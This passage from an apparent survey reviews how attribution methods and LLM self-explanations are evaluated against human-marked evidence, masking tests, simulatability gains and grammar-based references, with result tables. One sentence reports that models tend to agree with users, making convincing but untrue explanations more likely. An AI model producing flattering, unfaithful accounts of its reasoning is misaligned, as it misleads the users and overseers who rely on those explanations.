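| Model | e-SNLI: attribution | e-SNLI: prompt | MedicalBios: attribution | MedicalBios: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.7 | 50.9 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 58.9 |
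| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 44.3 | – | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 55.8 | – | 59.3 |
| Random words | 27 | 27 | 22 | 22 |

The researchers concluded from these results that prompted rationales agree better with human annotations. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the 100 biographies, where it is 7 to 19 points. On e-SNLI, the two kinds of explanation score about the same. The prompts also included part of the answer, the number of words the annotators had marked. Without that number, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on e-SNLI was 8 to 9 points lower.

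In an October 2024 revision, Fayyaz and colleagues reversed this conclusion, reporting that attribution methods usually agree better with people than prompted rationales do, especially after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had already narrowed the gap in their earlier results. When they trained Llama-2 on 5,000 e-SNLI pairs, the F1 of gradient times input rose by 9 points to 46.0, while that of the prompted rationales changed by at most 2 points and stayed around 50.

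### When masking the whole text changes nothing

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the highlighted words and counted how often the predicted label changed. Before fine-tuning, no choice of words could do well in this test on e-SNLI, because masking every word of both sentences changed only 2.3% of Mistral's predictions and 0.3% of Llama-2's. The open models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some of them produced the same label for almost any input. When the researchers masked the instruction too, up to 100% of predictions changed, which suggests that the answers depended mainly on the instruction.

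After fine-tuning, the models' predictions did depend on the sentences. The next table shows the percentage of e-SNLI predictions that changed when words were masked. The human marks again set the number of masked words.

| Masked words | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 52.7 | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Best prompt | 40.3 | 55.0 | 50.7 |
| Human marks | 49.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
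| Random words | 32.7 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| All words | 66.3 | 63.0 | 77.3 |

Attribution beats prompting for all three models. On MedicalBios it wins for two of the three, but the differences are only one or two biographies. The finding on faithfulness held in the revision, unlike the one on agreement. In the revised results, the best attribution method beats prompting on faithfulness in all nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset.

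On both datasets and with all three models, masking the words the annotators chose (the row for human marks) changed more predictions than masking the words the model named in its self-explanation. The annotators had never seen the model, yet on this test their marks identified the words that influenced its predictions better than its self-explanations did.

These results apply to fine-tuned models, which are closer to the classifiers of 2020 than to LLMs used with prompting alone. The test gives no usable answer for a prompted model that ignores its input, but it might give one for a model that classifies well without fine-tuning. Brandl and Eberle tested such models.

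### Three tasks, three languages, four model families

Brandl and Eberle used Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. The first task was to classify the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews. The data included 250 sentences in English, Danish and Italian, marked by two native speakers per language. The second task was to decide whether a news article contains evidence of a given sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. The third was to check claims about climate change against passages from Wikipedia, for which the researchers collected new marks from three annotators.

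For the first two tasks, the researchers asked for evidence only when the model had classified the text correctly. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between this evidence and the human marks.

| Task | Kappa between model and human marks |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
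| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The exceptions for sentiment are Mistral in Danish and Italian and Gemma3 in Danish, all slightly above 0.3. These models classified the sentences well in those languages, with a macro-F1 of at least 0.94, so classifying a text correctly didn't guarantee that a model would name the same words as people.

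Agreement is highest where keywords indicate the category. Articles about overtime contain words like "hours", and articles about violence contain "sexual". Articles about abuse of vulnerability rarely contain such keywords, and the models also classified them less accurately. The climate task is hard for people too, with an average kappa of only 0.36 between annotators, so Gemma3's 0.24 is less poor than it looks.

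These scores cover only correct answers, so they don't show what happens when a model is wrong, which is when a user most needs an explanation. The models often made mistakes in forced-labour classification, with macro-F1 between 0.25 and 0.79.

### What the masking curves compare

For sentiment and forced labour, Brandl and Eberle masked words step by step and tracked the difference between the probabilities of the correct and alternative answers. They compared human marks, self-explanations and two attribution methods, LRP and gradient times input. They left out the climate claims because there was no clear way to apply gradients to a collection of separate statements.

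Self-explanations caused the steepest drop, particularly in the first 5 to 10% of masked tokens. LRP did better than gradient times input but was worse at finding the first few important words. The researchers conclude that self-explanations contain faithful sets of words. This seems to contradict Fayyaz and colleagues, but the two tests differ in an important way.

A masking curve needs words ranked by importance, but a self-explanation only lists them. Brandl and Eberle used a search to rank them. They tested the listed words, masked the ones that lowered the probability difference most, and repeated this with the rest. If a model named "acting", "a" and "delight", and masking "delight" had the largest effect, the search would put it first. The search therefore tuned the word order for both the self-explanations and the human marks on the test itself, while LRP's order came from its own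 scores.

When the researchers masked the self-explanation's words in random order, the early dip disappeared. So the lists do contain influential words, but the dip depended on using the search to find them. A fairer comparison with LRP would apply the same search to LRP's top words. The comparison with people is already fair because the researchers applied the search to both the models' and the annotators' words, and the models' words were at least as effective.

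On the long news articles, the probability difference fell sharply and then recovered as masking continued. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the evidence that remains. Measuring at a single cut-off would hide this recovery, and which of two explanations ranks higher could depend on where the masking stops.

Humans, models and LRP also selected different kinds of words. In the forced-labour articles, people tended to mark phrases that told a story, such as those about a girl and her boss, while models tended to select facts and figures. The words LRP ranked as most important included names, places and publishers' labels such as "Reuters". Stop words like "the" and "of" made up 34 to 39% of the human selections and 35 to 38% of the models', but only 12 to 25% of LRP's. Self-explanations that quote whole phrases therefore match human marks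 more easily, as phrase-selecting attribution methods did on film reviews.

### Naming the right words without having used them

LLMs learn from human writing, including reviews, arguments and explanations of judgments. A model can learn that people who call a film good will point to the word "delight", much as it learns which word tends to follow another. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model produces a self-explanation by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it reached its prediction. They add that models tend to agree with users, which makes convincing explanations more likely whether or not they are true.

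Fayyaz and colleagues' results before fine-tuning provide the clearest evidence. Of the three open models, Llama-2 selected the words that best matched those people marked on e-SNLI, with an F1 of 50.9. It was also the model whose predictions hardly changed when the researchers masked the entire text. Llama-3 had the lowest agreement, and masking everything changed 70% of its predictions. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the rationales were for the correct label rather than the model's predicted label. But Llama-2 shows that a model can select human-like evidence from a text that has almost no influence on its classification.

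An experiment with rewritten texts separates the two abilities in larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on Movie Reviews and e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version. An edit counted as faithful if the answer changed. The researchers measured agreement with people as the share of edits that fell inside the human marks.

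In one condition, the model first had to name the key evidence for its prediction and then edit those words. The edits overlapped more with human marks but changed the model's answer less often. Kalyvas and colleagues take this to mean that the explanations reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drove the decision. Choosing between the prompts by agreement with human marks alone would therefore favor the less faithful one.

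The same study also found evidence in favour of self-explanations. Larger models did better on both measures, with size correlating at 0.87 with the share of changed answers and at 0.78 with overlap with people. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in changed answers. Part of this improvement may come from skill at writing rather than self-knowledge. A model that can turn a positive review into a clearly negative one will change its own answer, and most other classifiers' answers too.

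### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

A better test of self-knowledge is to compare a model's own explanation with one from someone else. If both predict what the model will do next equally well, the model's explanation contains no special information about itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues made this comparison for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026).

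Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a short description, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer in free text. Five other LLMs then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

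If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Each model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

Mayne and colleagues see this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. A more modest reading is that a model uses the same beliefs, about heart disease for example, both to answer and to explain its answer, so its explanation can predict its behaviour even if it has no access to its own workings. Which reading is right may not matter to a user who wants to know how the model will treat similar cases.

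In 5 to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve in a traffic dilemma and explained that it would avoid acting when the numbers of victims were equal, but it swerved when the pedestrians' sexes were swapped. Scale helped among the small Qwen 3 models, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend, so the steep rise that Kalyvas and colleagues measured may level off.

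*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test that included an attribution method. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

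| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Most influential token, from the attribution method | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence, from the attribution method | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

A single token doesn't help predict a model's answers, but the same method's best sentence helps more than the explanation the model writes after answering. Reasoning written before the answer gives a large gain, but only part of that gain is specific to the model that wrote it. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, which would help predict any competent reader's answers.

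*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to combine the two kinds of explanation by training LLMs to name the word that an attribution method found most influential. The attribution method's choice serves as a substitute for fully faithful explanations, which are not available as training data. A model trained this way will repeat the attribution method's mistakes, so agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

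### Gaps in the evidence

Masking tests have additional problems with LLMs. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that removing a comma can change a prediction. LLMs also sometimes still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word is gone, or refuse to answer because the damaged text is strange. Repeated runs and the usual random baseline would at least show how much of a change comes from these effects.

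Studies of human-marked words also test older models. Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026 but used models from 2024. Mayne and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these studies, but they studied free-text explanations of tabular data and had no human-marked words to compare. We found no study that compares human-marked words with the words named by the leading models of 2026, or with attribution scores computed for those models.

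## Can the evidence be had without annotators?

Grammar can supply reference evidence for some predictions. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb has to be plural because "children" is plural. Such matches between words, in number or gender, are called lexical agreement. A parser can find the verb's subject, so nobody needs to mark "children" by hand. A researcher can cut the sentence off before "are", have a model predict whether the verb will be singular or plural, and check whether an attribution method attributes the prediction to "children". For a plural verb, plural nouns before it are cues, and singular nouns such as "telescope" are attractors, which could mislead the model.

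Poerner and colleagues built the first tests of this kind for text. They argued that human marks are expensive and that a good method should show the evidence the classifier uses rather than the evidence people would use. The two can differ, as with the surname Kolstad.

### Finding the subject

They used about 1.6 million sentences from English Wikipedia that software had already tagged and parsed. Four small recurrent networks learned to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from the words before it. The networks were an LSTM, a GRU (which is simpler than an LSTM), and two variants, QLSTM and QGRU, that take in five words at a time. All four predicted 98.5 to 99.1% of the verbs correctly.

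The researchers scored the explanations with a strict and a lenient version of a pointing game. In the strict version, which applies only to correct predictions, a method scores a hit if its top-ranked word is the subject. In the lenient version, the top-ranked word only has to be a noun that matches the predicted number (singular or plural). For "the link provided by the editor above encourages", ranking "link" first is a hit in both versions, and ranking "editor" first is a hit only in the lenient one.

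Subjects often come directly before their verbs, so a rule that always picks the last word finds the subject in about 66% of cases. Picking a word at random finds it in 27%. A method therefore has to beat 66% to show that it does more than pick the last word.

The lenient version also covers the roughly 20,000 wrong predictions. For the GRU, LRP scored a hit on 95% of correct predictions but 58% of wrong ones. Part of this drop is due to the sentences themselves, because the hit rate for random choices also drops, from 33% to 12%. When a network wrongly predicts a plural, the sentence may contain few or no plural nouns for a method to find.

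### Stitching texts together

Subject-verb agreement tests whether a method can follow a link across a sentence. Topic and sentiment classifiers usually need only short, telling phrases. To test methods on these classifiers, Poerner and colleagues made hybrid documents by splitting test documents into sentences, shuffling them, and joining ten at a time. A classifier then labelled each hybrid. If the label was "electronics", a method scored a hit when its top word for that class came from an electronics post.

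The researchers made hybrids from Yelp reviews (two classes) and newsgroup posts (twenty classes). They threw out any hybrid that the classifier assigned to a class none of its sentences came from. This removed fewer than 0.1% of the Yelp hybrids and 14 to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids. For comparison, they ran the pointing game on 188 newsgroup posts with human-marked words, leaving out posts that the classifier got wrong.

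The table shows the share of hits for the LSTMs. LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' version of LIME.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Human-marked posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, times input | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
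| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Gradient norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Last word | – | – | – | 0.66 |

Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task, and LIMSSE only where short phrases decide the label. LIMSSE's samples contain at most six words, so it can't detect a link between words that are further apart. It scores 0.67 for subjects, which is no better than the last-word rule.

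For this LSTM, the seven methods rank in the same order on newsgroup hybrids as on human marks, apart from one tie. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to do without annotators. Hybrids are also more plentiful. The comparison used about 3,000 of them and roughly 140 human-marked posts, which are too few to show whether LIMSSE, at 0.76, is better than DeepLIFT, at 0.70.

But a hybrid document only shows whether a method found the right sentence. Decomposition, another method, splits a recurrent network's score into contributions from each time step. On the QGRU it scored 0.79 with hybrids and 0.36 with human marks. Poerner and colleagues suspect that it credited neighbours of the decisive word, because this network mixes five words at every step. Those neighbours are usually in the same sentence, so this error does not usually lower the score on a hybrid.

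The gradient norm did worse than gradient times input on the human-marked posts for all five networks in that comparison, and on the GRU it scored 0.26 against 0.80. But two years later, Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient norms were among the methods closest to human rationales. Both results come from human marks, so the source of the evidence can't explain the conflict, but the studies differ in their networks, tasks and scoring.

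Both automatic tests rest on assumptions with known exceptions. A positive review can contain a complaint, and it almost certainly contains neutral sentences. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable sign of the plural, but a method that ranks it first gets no hit because it is not a noun. Poerner and colleagues therefore distrust the absolute scores but consider comparisons between methods valid. The comparisons are valid only if the exceptions lower every method's score equally. A method that is better at finding words like "few" loses more hits than one that always picks a noun.

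*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) applies the strict pointing game to sentences made from templates, which vary the distance between subject and verb. In the simplest sentences, the subject got the highest score 65% of the time. In sentences like "the farmer that the parents love smiles", the highest score went to the subject 16% of the time, to the other noun 22% of the time, and to a word that was neither of the two nouns about 62% of the time.

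This paper uses the score to measure how interpretable the network is, whereas Poerner and colleagues used it to grade attribution methods. A low score could be due to either the network or the attribution method. Earlier LSTMs got only 50 to 52% of the verbs right in sentences of the second type, which is about chance, so a network may well not have been using the subject there.

### Cues against attractors

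Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to larger language models, which predict the next word instead of a label. After "At the polling station people", for example, a model might predict "vote". "People" explains why the verb is plural, but "polling station" explains why it is "vote" and not "sing". Because grammar does not determine the choice between "vote" and "sing", a correct explanation of "vote" would not match evidence based on number alone.

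Their solution is a probe. They remove the model's last layer, which chooses among all the words in the vocabulary, and train a new one that only chooses between singular and plural. The rest of the model stays fixed. Gradients that flow back through the new layer carry information about number and little else. The test then has four steps:

1. Cut the sentence off before the verb and let the model predict the verb's number.
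2. Sort the nouns before the verb into a cue set C, with the same number as the correct verb, and an attractor set A, with the other number.
3. Compute attribution scores φ for the number that the model predicted.
4. Compare the highest-scoring cue with the highest-scoring attractor.

If the model predicted the correct number, which Ding and Koehn call the expected case, the explanation passes when

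max φ(w) over C > max φ(w) over A

If the prediction was wrong, the inequality is reversed. For example, "the consultant that loves the parents" requires a singular verb, so "consultant" is the cue and "parents" is the attractor. An explanation with scores of 0.6 for "consultant" and 0.2 for "parents" passes if the model predicted the singular. If the model predicted the plural, the same scores fail, because "parents" presumably misled it and should have the higher score.

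Two of the four datasets test the grammatical number of verbs, and the other two test the gender of pronouns, where the cues are people of the same gender as the pronoun.

| Dataset | Feature | Kind of text | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB | number | natural sentences | 1,448 |
| Syneval | number | sentences from templates | 6,280 |
| CoNLL | gender | natural documents | 586 |
| Winobias | gender | sentences from templates | 1,000 |

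Ding and Koehn deliberately kept hard cases. In PTB, for instance, they excluded cases where the subject stands directly before the verb. This and their other rules left only 1,448 cases from 49,168 sentences. The Winobias texts, such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", allow either pronoun, so neither prediction is wrong, but Ding and Koehn count "she" as the expected case.

These datasets relied heavily on the work of annotators, who had labeled the parts of speech in PTB and linked pronouns to people in CoNLL, though for other purposes. The gender of the people in CoNLL came from rules of thumb, such as checking for titles like "Mrs." and using a program that guesses gender from names.

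### Stable or merely plausible

Ding and Koehn regard the comparison of cues and attractors as a test of plausibility because it checks an explanation against human intuition about grammar. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies it the same way. For faithfulness, Ding and Koehn added two consistency tests, both of which assume that an explanation should not change if the model makes its predictions in the same way.

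The input consistency test swaps nouns without changing the grammar. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The researchers then correlated the attribution scores for the two versions. Only the two template datasets allow such swaps. The model consistency test uses the same text with two models. The researchers trained a smaller network to imitate the original one and correlated the explanations of the two.

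They tested an LSTM, a QRNN (the same family as the QLSTM) and a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models. The models had 154 to 247 million parameters. All three attribution methods multiplied the gradient by the embedding. The table's first four columns show the share of plausibility tests passed, and the last two show average correlations for expected cases on Syneval.

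| Model and method | PTB | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias | Input consistency | Model consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 | 0.532 | 0.370 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 | 0.481 | 0.453 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.439 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 | 0.367 | 0.219 |
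| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 | 0.604 | 0.598 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

For the LSTM on Syneval, SmoothGrad passes 95.0% of the plausibility tests and integrated gradients passes 88.8%. But SmoothGrad's input consistency is much lower, at 0.481 against 0.736. Someone choosing a method by how well it matches grammar would pick SmoothGrad, even though its scores change far more when another singular noun replaces "consultant".

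The plausibility figures cover all cases, but nearly all of the difference comes from wrong predictions, where SmoothGrad passes 94.9% and integrated gradients 81.1%. For correct predictions the two are almost level, at 95.1% and 94.1%. The difference in input consistency appears for both correct and wrong predictions, and again on Winobias. Some of that difference may be chance variation, because SmoothGrad averaged only 30 noisy copies. Running it twice on the same sentence would show how much.

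The two measures do not conflict for the transformer, where SmoothGrad is both the most plausible and the most consistent method. For the QRNN, integrated gradients passed 79.7% of the Syneval tests on the full model and 98.1% on the smaller copy, which had one layer fewer. Ding and Koehn therefore advise researchers to test a method on the exact model they want to explain.

High consistency doesn't establish faithfulness either. A method that always gave its highest score to the second word would be perfectly consistent on both tests, provided the swaps didn't move any words, but it would reveal nothing about the model. Low consistency doesn't prove a fault, since a model may really treat "nun" and "woman" differently.

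### What the pass rate leaves out

Random scores pass about half of the plausibility tests, because most of the tests depend on which of two nouns scores higher. Adjusting for a chance level of 0.5 lowers SmoothGrad's score from 0.950 to 0.90 and that of integrated gradients from 0.888 to 0.78. The LSTM's plain gradient scores 0.304, which is below chance, so it gave the wrong noun the higher score in most of these sentences.

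The average can also hide a method that does well on only one kind of case. A rule that always credits the nearest noun passes 14% of the expected cases on Syneval and 86% of the alternative ones. On CoNLL it passes none of the expected cases and all of the alternative ones, because the researchers kept only texts in which the nearest person has the other gender.

For the LSTM, SmoothGrad with the norm instead of the product behaves much like this rule, passing 27.1% of expected and 95.9% of alternative cases on Syneval. A norm can't show that an attractor counts against the prediction, which is one reason Ding and Koehn left norms out of their main results. But for the LSTM's plain gradient, the norm did better than the product on all four datasets.

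The test also ignores every word that is neither a cue nor an attractor. An explanation can pass with its highest score on "that", as long as the cue scores higher than the attractor. This probably matters, since most of the top scores in the template sentences with the farmer and the parents fell on words other than the two nouns. Ding and Koehn acknowledge the gap and recommend combining the test with the consistency tests, which cover all the words.

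Finally, a model may use a cue that is not the subject. One PTB text begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" and continues with a singular verb. The small transformer predicted the singular, but all three attribution methods gave the highest score to "recovery" rather than the subject, "fact". The explanations pass because "recovery" is also singular, though Poerner and colleagues' strict version would count them as misses. If the model relied on "recovery", the methods were right and the model's correct answer was partly luck, but neither score can show whether it did.

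### One word instead of another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, narrowed the question an explanation answers, without changing the model, by explaining the difference between the scores of two possible next words. The same can be done with the two answer letters of a prompted classifier. For the text "Can you stop the dog from", an ordinary explanation of "barking" tends to credit "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". An explanation of why the model predicts "barking" instead of "crying" credits "dog".

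The test sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other, nearly identical, is not. Yin and Neubig wrote rules that find the evidence with the help of a parser. These are examples of the five phenomena they covered:

| Phenomenon | Sentence, with the correct and the wrong word | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself | teenagers |
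| Verb and suitable participants | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | respected |
| Determiner and noun | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | this |
| Subject and verb | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | sketch |
| Words that need a negative context | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | Even |

The last rule is debatable because it marks "even", while "ever" is wrong because the sentence lacks a word such as "not", and nobody can mark a missing word. Evidence from grammar thus has the same limitation as the human marks for neutral sentence pairs in e-SNLI, where the label also depends on something absent.

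Yin and Neubig applied the gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure (occlusion with a zero baseline) to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, transformers with 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters. One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/r over all texts, where r is the rank of the first piece of evidence in the explanation. Ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. Contrastive explanations beat them in most cases, and their advantage over ordinary explanations tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

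An ordinary explanation that ranks "from" first can therefore be correct and still fail the test, because the evidence applies only to the narrower question. With either the probe or the contrast, the explanation and the evidence concern the same question, but the probe explains a modified model.

Later work has reused the rules to compare new attribution methods. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies them to GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are very small by 2026 standards. *NormXLogit* (2024) uses five of BLiMP's sentence types and scores explanations by average precision, among other measures.

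### The sentence that holds the answer

Grammar can't identify the evidence for most classification tasks. In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) looked for a task whose definition fixes the evidence. They started from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, and for the rest the dataset records the answer's position. They turned this into the task of classifying whether a passage contains an answer to the question. For a correct "yes", the reference evidence is the sentence with the answer.

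They use the whole sentence because the answer alone is not enough. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", a classifier can't tell from "Paris" alone that the passage answers it, and may rely more on "the capital of France is". An attribution method's word scores must therefore be converted to sentence scores, by adding them or taking the largest.

Rychener and colleagues tested two classifiers, one based on RoBERTa and the other on ALBERT, both variants of BERT. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the right sentence first, when each sentence's score is the sum of its word scores.

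| Method | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.7 | 85.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 61.0 | 91.3 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| LIME, 10 samples | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| Random order | 24.6 | 25.4 |

The researchers conclude that methods with access to a model's gradients explain it better, but the comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage. LIME's default is 5,000 samples, more than the researchers could run, and its score was still rising steeply between 10 and 100 samples. Taking the largest word score instead of the sum lowered the plain gradient's results by 8 to 10 points, as much as the gap between some of the methods.

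The benchmark also includes a signal-to-noise ratio, but this does not separate good explanations from random ones. On RoBERTa, random scores got 37.7 and the plain gradient got 37.3. The formula squares the distance between the answer sentence's score and the average of the others, so an answer sentence scored far below that average counts as much as one scored equally far above it. Rychener and colleagues treat the ratio as a secondary measure.

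According to the paper, a model that succeeds at this task must base its prediction on the answer sentence. The paper's own check only partly supports this. Keeping only the answer sentence lowered RoBERTa's probability of "yes" by an average of 0.03, so that sentence is nearly always enough. Removing it lowered the probability by an average of 0.62. RoBERTa's probabilities change by almost exactly 0 or 1 in this test, so it still predicted "yes" for about 38% of the passages after the answer sentence was removed. For questions about Reddit posts, the share was 46%.

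In those cases something else in the passage was also enough for a "yes", perhaps a sentence that shares many words with the question. A faithful method may then rank that text first and be marked wrong. This could explain some of the 25% of passages on which the gradient missed. A researcher could check by separately scoring the passages where removing the answer changes the prediction.

### Word lists

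The easiest way to get reference evidence for sentiment or style without annotators would be to have a program mark every word in the texts that appears on a list of telling words. This method would ignore context. It would mark "delight" as positive evidence in "hardly a delight" and miss "the plot is thin", where no single word is negative on its own.

Someone also has to write the word list. Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, compared the words that people perceive as signs of a style with the words that matter to BERT. They hired 622 crowd workers to label 500 texts for politeness, sentiment, offensiveness and five emotions, and to highlight the words that led them to each label. Three workers judged each combination of text and style. One can derive a word list from their dataset, Hummingbird, but this still requires annotators because the dataset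 is itself human-marked evidence.

The workers agreed on 73.2% of the labels on average but on only 27.7% of the words. A word's perception score is the average of the three workers' marks, each counted as 1 for the style, −1 for its opposite and 0 for no mark. Hayati and colleagues correlated these scores with BERT's integrated gradients over the whole vocabulary. The correlation was highest for joy, at 0.288, and for positive and negative sentiment, at 0.273. For offensiveness it was only 0.088, but it rose to 0.224 for words that appeared more often, so noisy scores for rare words explain part of the low correlation.

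Both people and BERT gave high scores to "lovely" and "delightful". BERT also scored content words such as "movies" and "baseball" highly for joy, though people did not see them as signs of joy. Hayati and colleagues do not conclude that BERT was wrong. Such words can help a model predict the label if they are common in joyful texts in the training data.

They then used each list as a crude classifier that assigned a style to any text containing at least one of the list's top N words. The human list did better for most styles, but BERT's did better for impoliteness, negative sentiment and fear. For fear, BERT's useful words included "facebook" and "theatre", which also appear in the test texts. People compiling a list of fear words would leave these out, so a method scored against their list would lose points for reporting them.

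Hummingbird has only five hundred texts, and *StyLEx* (2022) describes a way to extend it. A model learns from Hummingbird which words people perceive as stylistic, then predicts such words for datasets with thousands of texts. The paper uses these predictions as training data. Using them to test attribution methods would be risky, because a method would lose points wherever the model's predictions were wrong.

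## Does agreement show that an explanation is faithful?

When an attribution method gives its highest scores to the words that people marked, a researcher can conclude that the method is faithful only by assuming that the model relied on those words too. An agreement score can't test this assumption.

### What a high or a low score can mean

The meaning of a score depends on whether the method tracks the model's evidence and whether that evidence resembles what people marked:

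| | Model relies on the marked words | Model relies on other words |
|---|---|---|
| Method tracks the model's evidence | High score, and the method has earned it | Low score, although the method is right |
| Method doesn't track it | Low score, or a high one if the method favours such words anyway | Low score, or a high one for an explanation that is wrong |

A high score therefore rules out only the case where the method is faithful and the model relies on unmarked words. A low score rules out only the case where the method is faithful and the model relies on the marked words. Scores in the middle are just as ambiguous, because real models usually rely on some marked words and some unmarked ones.

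A simple program can get a high score without using the model. It gives a 1 to every word on a list of positive words and a 0 to every other word. For "the plot is thin but the acting is a delight", it gives "delight" a 1. If the annotator marked only "delight", the program's average precision is 1. The program would give the same explanation for a classifier that relies on "delight", one that relies on "acting", and one with random weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the principle, from a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after the model's weights are replaced by random ones.

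This lookup program is a thought experiment, but part of a real method's agreement with people can also come from something other than the model's training. In Atanasova and colleagues' tests on e-SNLI, the gradient norm of an untrained LSTM already matched human annotations clearly better than random scores did. Running a method on an untrained copy of the model reveals a pure lookup, because its scores don't change. Passing this test doesn't show that a method is faithful, since its scores may change with the weights and still point to the wrong words.

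The surname Kolstad in the newsgroup posts illustrates the opposite error, a low score for what is probably a correct finding. About 85% of its occurrences are in posts to the electronics group. If the twenty groups are about equally large, the expected share for a word unrelated to the topic is 5%. In the excerpt that Poerner and colleagues print, the name is in the sender's address, and it might help a classifier because the author's joke about gravity pulling down photons sounds more like physics than electronics. An annotator has no reason to know how often this person posts to the electronics group.

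Still, the researchers say only that classifiers *probably* learned the name as a cue. Replacing it with another surname would help to test this. If the probability of "electronics" fell, LRP had received a low score against the annotator's marks for a correct attribution. If the probability stayed the same, LRP may have been wrong to highlight the name, and the low score would be justified.

### Do accurate models use human-like evidence?

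Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reject human marks as ground truth but concede that when attribution scores match the marks, the similarity may well come from the model, because methods based on gradients or on erasing words do not use the marks. The argument is stronger for an accurate model trained on data without accidental patterns. Such a model must use something that correlates with the label, and the words people would mark may be most of what is available.

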